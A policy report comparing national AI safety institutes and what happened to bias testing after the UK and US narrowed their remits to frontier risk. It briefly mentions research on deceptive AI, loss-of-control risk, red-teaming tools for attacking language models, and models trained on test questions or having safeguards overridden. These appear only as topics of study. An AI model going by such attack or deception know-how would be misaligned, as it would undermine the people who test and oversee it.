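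Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is testing whether an AI system that sounds caring makes people worse at judging its medical advice. He plans to use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell good advice from bad from how willing they are to accept any advice. The usual measure is:

*d′* = *z*(share of good advice accepted) − *z*(share of bad advice accepted)

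Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If patients accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's good advice and 20% of its bad advice, *d′* is about 1.7. If they accept 90% of a warm chatbot's good advice but also 60% of its bad advice, *d′* falls to about 1.0. They follow more good advice but are worse at telling it from bad advice. The UK institute's trial of personal advice measured how often people followed a chatbot's recommendations, and that rate alone can't show whether their judgement got worse.

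A second Canadian experiment also addresses a question the UK institute left open. The UK institute's study of nearly 77,000 people measured single conversations. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will survey a representative sample of voters several times and compare those who talk politics with the same chatbot repeatedly to those who do so once.

These are mostly descriptions of plans, and the one-year grants from March 2026 are still running. But the research does cover a broad range of topics, and CIFAR's independence probably protects that range. CIFAR chose the dialect project and has already awarded the grant, so a minister could not end it with a name change and a letter, the method Kyle used. CIFAR's programme still depends on federal money, though.

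Grants make it harder to study present harms and frontier risk together. Each team picks its own models and methods, so CIFAR can fund a study of dialect and a study of deceptive AI without anyone examining the same model for both problems. A university team with C$100,000 is also unlikely to get access to a frontier model before its release.

### The government's own projects

The government's stream has published less. The Canadian institute took part in the international network's joint test of AI agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The institute's first blog post appeared on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) advises evaluators to report enough for readers to understand and trust a result. This advice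 is useful for testing any harm, but the document contains no findings about a model.

By then the institute had a much more urgent task. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the shooter had opened a second account. According to iNFOnews, the government said AI minister Evan Solomon would ask the Canadian institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office.

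On 10 April, Solomon said the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But on 30 April he said the institute was still working with the company to get access to its safety protocols, Lethbridge News Now (2026) reported. He may have meant different documents. Either way, the institute needed OpenAI's cooperation because it has no power to demand anything.

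The case also shows how a minister can direct the institute without changing its remit. Whether a company should report a dangerous customer is a question about present harm and has little to do with the model's capabilities. It reached the institute because eight people had died and the public wanted an answer, and a biased lending model would rarely cause an event like that.

The government's longer-term plans lean towards advanced models. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) promised the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. It acknowledged that algorithmic bias can hurt vulnerable groups, but proposed to address this by updating laws and standards. In October 2026, Canada and the UK renewed their partnership with more emphasis on frontier risks. They agreed to explore staff exchanges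 and coordinated evaluations, and to use the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels for sensitive reports, according to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two streams may therefore be dividing by subject, with bias studied through the grants and frontier risk in the government's own work.

### Should Canada have started with catastrophe?

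Two critics, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), argued in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* that the Canadian institute should focus primarily on severe global dangers, such as loss of control, that countries can only address together. They expected this to protect Canadians and win Canada a place at the centre of international negotiations.

Two months later, Papernot and Régis replied, in effect, that AI must be safe to be adopted, because people won't use AI they don't trust. That explains why they cared about deepfakes and discrimination, but it doesn't show that those risks are more important than loss of control. A better defence is that Canada had little money, so funding neglected subjects made more sense than duplicating the tests of a richer British institute. Lowey contrasts CIFAR's C$27 million with the roughly US$25 billion that Amazon alone expected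 to invest each quarter of 2025.

CIFAR also did part of what the critics asked by joining the UK's alignment fund. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs had themselves wanted some of the money to go to social scientists, humanities scholars and lawyers working on how to govern AI.

### France's federation

France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, just before the Paris summit. INESIA is a federation of four members: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a public research institute for computer science; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team that helps regulators analyse online platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads it, according to Indiplomacy, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate helps to steer it.

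The French government promised scientific study of AI's effects as well as its security, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). LNE (2025) describes two aims, national security and the public trust needed for AI to spread through society. Trust could easily include fairness, since a woman wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool has good reason to distrust it. But of the two bodies that steer INESIA, one is responsible for security and the other for business, and the institute's four members do not include France's data-protection authority or its equality ombudsman.

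A federation can start work quickly. LNE had measured AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Many of these systems must have been much simpler than a frontier model, so INESIA started with access to skills in testing ordinary AI that the UK institute never built up. For instance, LNE's engineers could, if asked, measure whether a speech-recognition system makes more mistakes with women's voices.

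It is harder to say whether anyone will ask. INESIA is a federation that covers what its members already do, so a subject none of them works on will probably stay uncovered until another body joins. The institute's output is also hard to separate from its members', because LNE would have gone on testing AI without INESIA. INESIA's work under its own name includes a post in the 2026 series on good evaluation practice, to which Canada also contributed. French officials also took part in the joint test of AI agents. Both the post and the test are about methods, and neither addresses discrimination.

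In February 2025 the French government presented INESIA as a way to create trust and called it a first in Europe (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, 2025). The UK had opened its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim could be true only among EU member states.

One objection to the French approach is that it put adoption ahead of safety. Lisa Soder, a policy researcher whom Lowey quotes, feared that the Paris summit would showcase successful AI projects at the expense of setting limits for powerful companies. INESIA has a similar weakness, because a government that wants trust mainly to increase adoption may not welcome bad news. One answer comes from Clara Chappaz, the minister who announced INESIA, who argued that people need to understand AI models before they can use them with confidence. ANSSI's membership gives this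 answer some support, since a cybersecurity agency exists to find flaws. The answer is weaker for discrimination, because no member's main job is to find it.

### India's hub and spokes

India's institute is part of the "Safe and Trusted" section of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. Universities, research institutions and companies join the institute and take on projects. According to a government text published by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, they are to use Indian datasets and take account of India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Research on bias fits these instructions at least as well as research on frontier risk does.

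In December 2024, a month before ministers announced the institute, the Indian government told the upper house of Parliament that it had already chosen eight projects (Rajya Sabha, 2024). They covered bias mitigation, privacy tools, algorithm auditing, explainable AI, ethical frameworks, governance testing, synthetic data and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). The government was still consulting companies, academics and civil society about the institute's scope, so much of the institute's breadth came from these earlier projects.

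The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five more projects the following October:

- Three deal with deepfakes. One team is building a detector for faked voices that works in real time. In another, an engineering institute and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh are working on faked video and audio and forged handwritten signatures.
- Digital Futures Lab and Karya are measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture, and will make their benchmark a free public resource.
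- A company and a university are building Anvil, a tool for attacking language models to find their security flaws.

The agriculture project shows what a local institute can add. A tester might ask a farming chatbot how to get credit to buy seed, once as a man and once as a woman, and see whether it assumes that only the man owns land. The UK institute used the same method to test career advice, but an evaluator in London would be unlikely to think of this question or to know which answers would mislead an Indian farmer.

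None of the 13 projects is described as a study of weapons or loss of control. Anvil comes closest to frontier risk, but security flaws can matter just as much in a simple customer-service chatbot.

### The case for local harms

In September 2024 Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of the think tank Carnegie India, published *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay on what an Indian institute might look like. It offered "loose thoughts", subtitled "The India Way", drawn from discussions with people in industry, government and civil society. More than a year later, *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (The Tribune, 2025) reported that Chaudhuri contrasted India's concern for adoption and public benefit with the debates about superintelligence common in the US and China.

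Part of the argument for starting from local harms is that very few people outside India will check whether a model gives sound advice in Marathi or treats women farmers fairly, while the UK institute already tests whether unreleased models help with weapons and hacking. Singapore's bias challenge, in which most of the successful attempts were in regional languages, suggests that such checks would find problems. An Indian project on bias therefore probably adds more knowledge than another chemistry test of the same model.

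International politics had been moving the same way. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The emphasis on existential risk drew sharp criticism for distracting from privacy, fairness and other harms that AI was already doing, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026). India co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit, which adopted a wider agenda, and hosted the next one in February 2026. The first summit, at Bletchley, had been called the AI Safety Summit, and India called its own the AI Impact Summit. Hosting gave India's approach a much larger audience, but it can't explain the institute's choice of subjects, since the IndiaAI Mission had selected all 13 projects by October 2025.

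The main objection to India's approach is that severe risks cross borders. If a new model makes cyberattacks much easier, Indian banks and hospitals will be targets whatever the IndiaAI Safety Institute works on. India can reply that other institutes will publish warnings, and that its own money is better spent on what they miss. That reply was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. In June 2026 American officials reportedly told the US institute to pause its public reports, and Canada and the UK plan to share sensitive findings through an alliance that does not include India. India was also not listed as a participant in the joint test of AI agents. It may need at least a few people of its own who can test a frontier model, if only to know what to ask the countries that do.

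## Who took over the work on bias that the institutes gave up?

When Kyle excluded bias from the UK institute's work in February 2025, he named two programmes in his department that were dealing with it instead. The first, a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, ended the following month. The second, support for AI assurance, still runs, but most of its new money is for highly capable AI systems. Britain's data protection regulator has stepped up its work on hiring software, but the equality regulator says it lacks the money to do much more.

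### A grant scheme in its last weeks

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 with Innovate UK, which awards government innovation grants. It attracted 75 bids, according to The Open University, one of the four winners. The winners shared just over £465,000, and two regulators advised them. DSIT's closing report, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), describes what the winners found.

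The recruitment project most resembled the UK institute's experiment on career advice. Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting generated nearly identical CVs for four jobs and gave them names associated with different sexes and ethnic groups. They asked nine language models to rank eight CVs at a time, 200 times for each job. If the names had no effect, each CV would rank first about 25 times.

One model favoured women and Black candidates for a human-resources job, but men and Asian candidates for a software engineering job. An average across the jobs could hide this, because opposite preferences partly cancel out. The companies compared the models by their disparate impact ratios, which researchers usually calculate like this:

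ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

If women came first in 60 of 200 rankings and men in 140, the ratio would be about 0.43. Equal treatment would give a ratio of about 1. DSIT's report doesn't give the actual ratios or name the models tested, so an employer can't use it to choose a model. However, the companies released an open-source tool, Fairground, for testing hiring software.

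Researchers at King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. On more than 10,000 patient records, it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The training data also reflected hospitals' failure to identify women at risk. The researchers redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians at a workshop agreed with about 90% of its results. That is encouraging, but their agreement is weak evidence that the model is fair, because the bias against women came from clinical practice.

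The Open University tested its own software for alerting tutors to students who may need help, and found varying amounts of gender and disability bias across courses. It used two measures. Statistical parity compares how often the software flags each group, and equal opportunity compares how often it correctly identifies the students in each group who need help. The two can conflict. If disabled students drop out more often, software that finds every struggling student will satisfy equal opportunity but not statistical parity. The university recommends that institutions decide which values matter most to them before they choose a measure.

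The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative. It found no significant gap between statements about richer and poorer parts of the world, although the model's performance on real news was inconsistent. DSIT overstated this result when it wrote that all four projects had detected some bias.

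The challenge's entire budget was about 0.7% of the UK institute's £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for the institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The comparison is rough, because four short research projects need less staff and computing than tests of frontier models. DSIT's closing report announced no second round of the challenge, so this part of Kyle's answer was out of date within weeks.

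### What happened to AI assurance

AI assurance means checking whether an AI system works as its maker claims and complies with the law. It includes bias audits and security tests, so money for assurance may do nothing about discrimination.

The government team that had led this work was already breaking up when Kyle wrote his letter. In January, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2025), which began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* that other parts of DSIT would absorb its work. A minister, Ian Murray (2025), explained in *Innovation* that the AI Opportunities Unit had taken over assurance, the Government Digital Service had taken over work on responsible AI in the public sector, and a digital inclusion team had taken over research on public attitudes.

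Murray's answers don't show whether the work shrank in the move. An MP asked how many people now did the unit's old job. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, Murray (2025) replied that the unit had about 32.9 full-time staff in spring 2024, but gave no figure for its successors because their functions weren't directly equivalent.

The focus did shift away from bias. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out an £11 million fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of "high-capability AI systems". It mentions bias audits mainly as an example of a process that might one day be certified. DSIT had good reason to worry about quality, given research it cited suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

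Most of the fund seems to have gone to a new Centre for AI Measurement. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million for the centre to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the centre a central pillar of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If all of the centre's money came from the fund, about £500,000 was left for other projects, which is roughly the size of the old fairness challenge. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund as active in July.

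A consortium to turn assurance into a profession started work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information that assurance firms need from clients. These could eventually improve bias audits. Kyle moved work on bias from the UK institute to the programme, but the programme now relies partly on the institute's expertise, because the institute and the National Physical Laboratory lead its measurement work.

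The department that Kyle said was addressing the problem is also disappearing. In July 2026 the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* divided DSIT's functions among other ministries. AI strategy and the UK institute went to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry. The announcement did not specify who would run AI assurance.

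### The equality and data protection regulators

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, so it is the obvious body to deal with discriminatory AI. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) that the EHRC's main problem was capacity, not a lack of powers. Its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over the past decade. That is about a quarter of the UK institute's budget, and it has to fund all the EHRC's work on discrimination and human rights, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

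The EHRC can still help individuals. It supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face-recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, did not recognise him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded the case alone. The EHRC's lawyers have also written guidance, with six case studies, for councils that buy AI, according to Ali-Adib's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (2025).

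But Local Government Lawyer reported that the EHRC had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the government's AI principles because ministers had not provided any extra money. Ministers had also promised to discuss regulators' needs before the spending review, but Stephenson said the EHRC never had that conversation.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has been much more active on hiring. In 2024 it audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). It then talked to more than 30 employers. Its *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many of them were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, so they needed more safeguards. The ICO also told employers to monitor their tools more thoroughly for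 bias. It did not audit these employers, and because they took part voluntarily, the worst offenders may have stayed away.

The ICO opened a consultation on guidance about automated decisions in March 2026 and is preparing a code of practice. Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reports that the ICO is also auditing police forces' use of face recognition and talking to 11 major model developers about data protection. Those talks may touch on bias, but they don't replace testing whether a model gives girls and boys different advice. The ICO will soon be able to make a company pay for an outside technical report on its system.

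Ministers did not check whether the regulators had filled the gap. A year after Kyle's letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in its hearing *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He had not seen any single review of gaps in AI regulation, and said he would hope that the equality regulator was considering AI. He pointed out that discrimination law already applies to AI as it does to any other technology, but somebody still has to find the discrimination.

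The table sorts the British work by what happened to it.

| Work | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute's bias tests | Ended | No regulator has announced a replacement; the CV study came closest and finished in March 2025 |
| Fairness grants | Ended | Four projects, with no further round announced |
| AI assurance | Moved | Now more focused on highly capable systems; no staff figures for a comparison |
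| Equality regulator's work on AI | Unclear | Total budget shrank after inflation; no separate figure for AI |
| Data protection regulator's work on hiring | Grew | Audits in 2024, then a wider review and new guidance |

The ICO's work is the strongest support for Kyle's defence, but it began before he renamed the institute and did not depend on the change.

### American agencies and states

In 2024, Elizabeth Kelly defended the US institute's narrow focus by pointing to regulators that already had powers over lending and hiring. The Trump administration discouraged agencies from using the most relevant of those powers. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Most discrimination by software is of this kind, because a model that marks women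 down has usually not been instructed to. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules.

Some states have passed laws against discriminatory AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, though legislators later postponed it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's, saying it might force models to produce false results.

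These measures suggest that federal work shrank while some states took on more, but they do not show by how much. The main federal employment regulator counts complaints by traits such as race or sex and by what the employer did, not by whether software was involved, so its totals don't show how many AI cases it pursued before and after January 2025. The Illinois and Colorado laws regulate companies but don't create a public laboratory to test models, and NIST's ARIA pilot did not fill that gap.

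### Who tests models for social harm?

Universities and other outside researchers do much of the published testing for bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources that appeared afterwards, most of them from outsiders. The paper looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

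Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report that did not mention bias scored 0, and one that only acknowledged that a model could be biased scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation scored 2, and a result with enough detail for a reader to understand it scored 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper found by searching for bias tests will nearly always describe one in detail, while a developer's report scored 0 whenever it left a subject out. The scores also measure how much an evaluator disclosed, not the quality of the test.

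The trend among developers is more informative because its figures are comparable with each other. The quarterly bias scores, weighted by the number of models, average about 0.9 across 2022 and 2023 and about 0.6 from January 2024 through September 2025. The score recovered to 1.09 in the last of those quarters, so the decline may not last, though that quarter included only 11 models. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

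Interviews with ten people at organisations that develop models suggest why. One, from a company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". They also said that companies often run bias tests only if the tests help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another interviewee thought that bias depended too much on context for any good test to exist. The UK institute's career-advice experiment and the CV study are counterexamples to that view, at least for particular uses.

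Reuel and colleagues also looked at reports that developers had produced with the UK institute and two private testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, but left them out of the dataset because the reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Outside researchers had concentrated on popular American and Chinese models, so a less well-known model might get no independent test for bias.

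A larger private auditing industry might not fill this gap either. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination could fit under unintended behaviour, but they do not give it as an example.

Outside researchers rarely get early access to a model, so when the UK institute stopped testing for bias, developers became almost the only people who could find it before release.

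## Should one institute study both bias and frontier risk?

A small testing body has good reasons to focus on the most dangerous models. Across the nine jurisdictions, though, those reasons are a better argument for separate teams and secure rooms than for not studying discrimination at all.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which research topics count as AI safety, so the term does not settle whether one institute should study both bias and frontier risk. To decide what a public body should do, governments need arguments about staff, secrets, access and trust.

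### Scarce experts and a clear task

Araujo and colleagues set out the case for specialising. Safety testing is a technical subject that scientists can make progress on, and a shared mission makes it easier for governments, companies and researchers to cooperate. The UK, US and Japanese institutes therefore deliberately left out other parts of AI policy.

Experts are also scarce. Roll Call reported that the House bill to write the US institute into law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. The bill's sponsor proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear. An institute with a dozen staff and a limit on hiring can't cover many subjects well.

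But experts are not interchangeable. A chemist who can judge whether a chatbot's instructions would produce a nerve agent has little to add to a study of career advice. Cancelling the study therefore frees money, computing and managers' attention, but no chemists. The UK government wrote in 2023 that it needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", and its institute hired social scientists, who went on to study persuasion and companionship.

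A lack of resources also doesn't explain the institutes' choices well. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the UK institute the only well-resourced one in the group, yet it gave up its work on bias while its staff was growing. Singapore ran a nine-country bias exercise with help from a nonprofit and outside experts.

There is stronger evidence that a clear task helps. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The institute's first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). No other institute in the group has published as much. But the report also covered emotional reliance on chatbots and voters' use of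 AI, so the institute did this work while running a fairly broad programme.

### Secrets, access and politics

Some tests need classified knowledge, including hacking tests, for which the National Security Agency (NSA) sets secret standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that when a model exceeds the NSA's threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before selected partners receive the model.

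Bias researchers usually need to work in the open. They recruit members of the public, publish their prompts and invite people to argue about what counts as offensive, which would be difficult in a building where every visitor needs a security clearance. This is a good argument for separate premises but a weaker one for separate institutions, because some institutions already do both secure and open research. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centres to check the NSA's standards, and its candidates include secure laboratories at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, two universities that also do a great deal of open research.

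An institute may also need a narrow scope to get access to unreleased models. A developer might share a model with people looking for weapons risks but hesitate if the same people could publish a table of its biases. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps the UK in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents, so losing access would be a serious setback.

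However, both the UK and US institutes tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, before either government had removed discrimination from its institute's remit. Narrowing the remit did not secure access either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the UK institute's access had been under threat. A company may still have objected to bias tests in private, but there is little public evidence that any did.

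Araujo and colleagues think an institute can work more easily with companies if it leaves regulation to other agencies. An institute could do this and still test for bias, since measuring whether a model gives different groups different career advice is no more regulatory than measuring how well it can hack.

The political argument for separating the two kinds of research comes more from events than from published arguments. After Trump took office, a conservative legal group demanded every document in which the US institute had mentioned "harmful bias". A director who wanted to protect the chemistry tests could reasonably have concluded that research on discrimination put them at too much risk.

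The institute was still in danger after its bias work ended. Carvao (2025) read the renaming of June 2025 as a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness, which suggests that "safety" was unwelcome too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the institute. By then its remit was almost entirely security and competition with China.

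The political risk of studying bias also varies by country. Singapore's government publicised its findings on racial and gender stereotypes, and India's included a project on gender bias in its national AI programme. This argument for separation is therefore strong in the United States but much weaker elsewhere.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) is the fullest published argument for a broader UK institute. It draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals, and makes three complaints about testing models:

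- The tests have technical limits. A developer can train a model on the test questions, and current methods are particularly bad at measuring effects on minoritised communities.
- A small change to a product can alter the model's behaviour or override its safeguards. The version the institute tests may therefore behave differently from the one the public uses.
- Safety depends on use. A regulator can judge a drug or a car engine because it knows roughly how people will use it, but a test of GPT-4 reveals little about the safety of an app built on it.

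NIST's meal-planning test, which annotators and users scored very differently, illustrates the last complaint, because testing only one way would have hidden the disagreement.

The argument supports studying AI in use, which need not include studying discrimination. Since the UK institute excluded bias, it has kept studying how people use chatbots, so it took part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's advice while dropping the subject that most concerned its critics. Extending the argument to discrimination requires another premise, that treating people unequally is one of the main ways a system goes wrong in use. The evidence from hiring, medicine and student support makes that premise easy to defend.

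No safety institute could also test a general-purpose model in every context, because people use such models for almost anything, whereas a drug treats only a few conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that a safety institute work with sector regulators. A health regulator, for instance, could choose the clinical setting, and the safety institute could supply the technical skill. Andrew Strait, who co-wrote the essay, later said that current tests "can provide useful insights" but have significant limitations, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

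The proposal called for a longer list of subjects, but also for legal powers to obtain models and training data and to block unsafe releases. In May 2024, three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the early access it had requested. Two and a half years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access as one of ten gaps in British policy. The essay put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, which is well above the institute's £66 million and might require a levy on companies. A government could pay for a few bias experiments without accepting the new powers or the larger budget.

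### Do the two kinds of harm share methods and causes?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the research literature to find out whether AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They searched two databases on 1 November 2023 and added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They narrowed the 2,783 candidates to 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk.

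Among the AI safety papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the largest group was about noise and outliers, where a model fails because its data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers discussed extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on making machines reliable, and that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple. Resistance to attack, for example, matters for today's systems and for much more powerful ones.

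The review is good evidence that safety research was broad, but only indirect evidence about bias. None of its eight types is discrimination. This is partly because the search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords, and a study of unfair hiring might not use one. The review also excluded papers specific to one application. It therefore can't show how much research on bias and research on weapons have in common.

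The institutes have used similar methods to study bias and frontier risk. The career-advice experiment and the tests of dangerous requests both needed varied prompts, repeated runs and reliable grading. Humane Intelligence recruited people to attack chatbots for NIST and then to look for stereotypes in Singapore. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits interdisciplinary teams in "responsible AI" with adapting red-teaming from cybersecurity and developing audits for unjust outputs.

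Both kinds of harm depend partly on language. In tests led by Singapore, both stereotypes and the strength of safeguards against crime varied by language. A developer who trains a model less thoroughly in Malay than in English may leave both stereotypes and weak safeguards in its Malay responses. An institute that studied stereotypes and criminal requests together would be more likely to notice the shared cause.

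It makes sense for work on bias and work on frontier risk to share software, graders and translators, but mostly not specialists. Deciding whether a model's help is dangerous takes a biologist, while deciding whether a difference in treatment is unfair may take a lawyer. The two also need different amounts of evidence, because a single answer can prove that a model gives dangerous help, but discrimination usually shows only across many answers.

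### Who decides which harms count?

People may reasonably expect a publicly funded body to study the harms they suffer. Lazar and Nelson raised this concern in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), before any of the institutes existed. They observed that large AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that a broad agenda wins allies. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that a financial model should resist manipulation, and visible benefits now can sustain support for work on more distant dangers. Some object that fear of extinction attracts attention and funding, but Kasirzadeh replies that this becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

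The coalition argument has mixed support. The UK institute's work on child abuse images has benefited the public, though the institute did not address discrimination. In the US, politicians of both parties defended the narrower institute because it tested Chinese models. The Biden administration had tried the broader coalition. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes "safety" in Biden's 2023 order as covering everything from civil rights to biosecurity, which allowed groups with different concerns to work together. Civil-rights groups joined the US institute's consortium, but the institute never published a test for discrimination.

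Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the UK institute's legitimacy as "strained". A minister created it without legislation, its mandate changed twice in 15 months, and its scope left out bias and discrimination. Rost is wrong that it also left out broader societal harms, since the institute still studies persuasion, emotional reliance and the effects of AI on work. Rost gives the EU's AI Act the same grade for legitimacy even though it covers discrimination, so a broader scope alone evidently doesn't earn a better grade.

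### Nine jurisdictions compared

"None known" in the table leaves open work that an institute has kept private.

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Parent ministry or host | Access to unreleased models | Discriminatory bias in the remit | Bias research published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office; science department until July 2026 | Yes, voluntary | Yes in 2023; excluded in 2025 | Two experiments in 2024 |
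| US | Executive decision | Commerce | Yes, voluntary | Guidance promised in 2023; gone in 2025 | None known |
| EU | AI Act | European Commission | Legal power to test models since August 2026 | Yes, in law | None known |
| Japan | Government decision | Agency under the economy ministry | None known | Yes | Guide and testing tool; benchmark in preparation |
| Singapore | Government designation | Nanyang Technological University | None known | Through a partner agency | Challenge results in 2025, from that agency |
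| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Public laboratory under the science ministry | None known | Not named, but possible | None known |
| Canada | Government decision | Industry ministry | None known | Added by the grant-maker | Dialect project under way |
| France | Government decision | Defence and security secretariat; economy ministry | None known | Not named | None known |
| India | Government programme | Electronics and IT ministry | None known | Yes | Gender-bias project under way |

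Early access to models is the factor most clearly linked to a narrower scope. The UK and US institutes, the only two with an established record of testing unreleased models, are also the only two whose governments dropped discrimination from their remit. The short time available for testing before a release may be part of the reason.

Statutes affect what an institute studies less than the EU's example suggests. A statute protects work on a subject if lawmakers name that subject, but South Korea's statute names no particular harm, and the institutes in Japan, Singapore and India work on bias without a statute. The parent ministry explains even less, because the American, Japanese and Canadian institutes all answer to ministries concerned with business but have made different choices about what to study.

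Institutes that study both bias and frontier risk tend to share the work with other organizations. Japan relies on companies to run tests, Singapore on a partner agency, Canada on a grant-maker, and India on universities and nonprofits. In each of these countries, those partners could take up bias without displacing the institute's weapons-related tests. France is the exception, since it divides the work among a federation of four bodies, none of which has discrimination as its main job.

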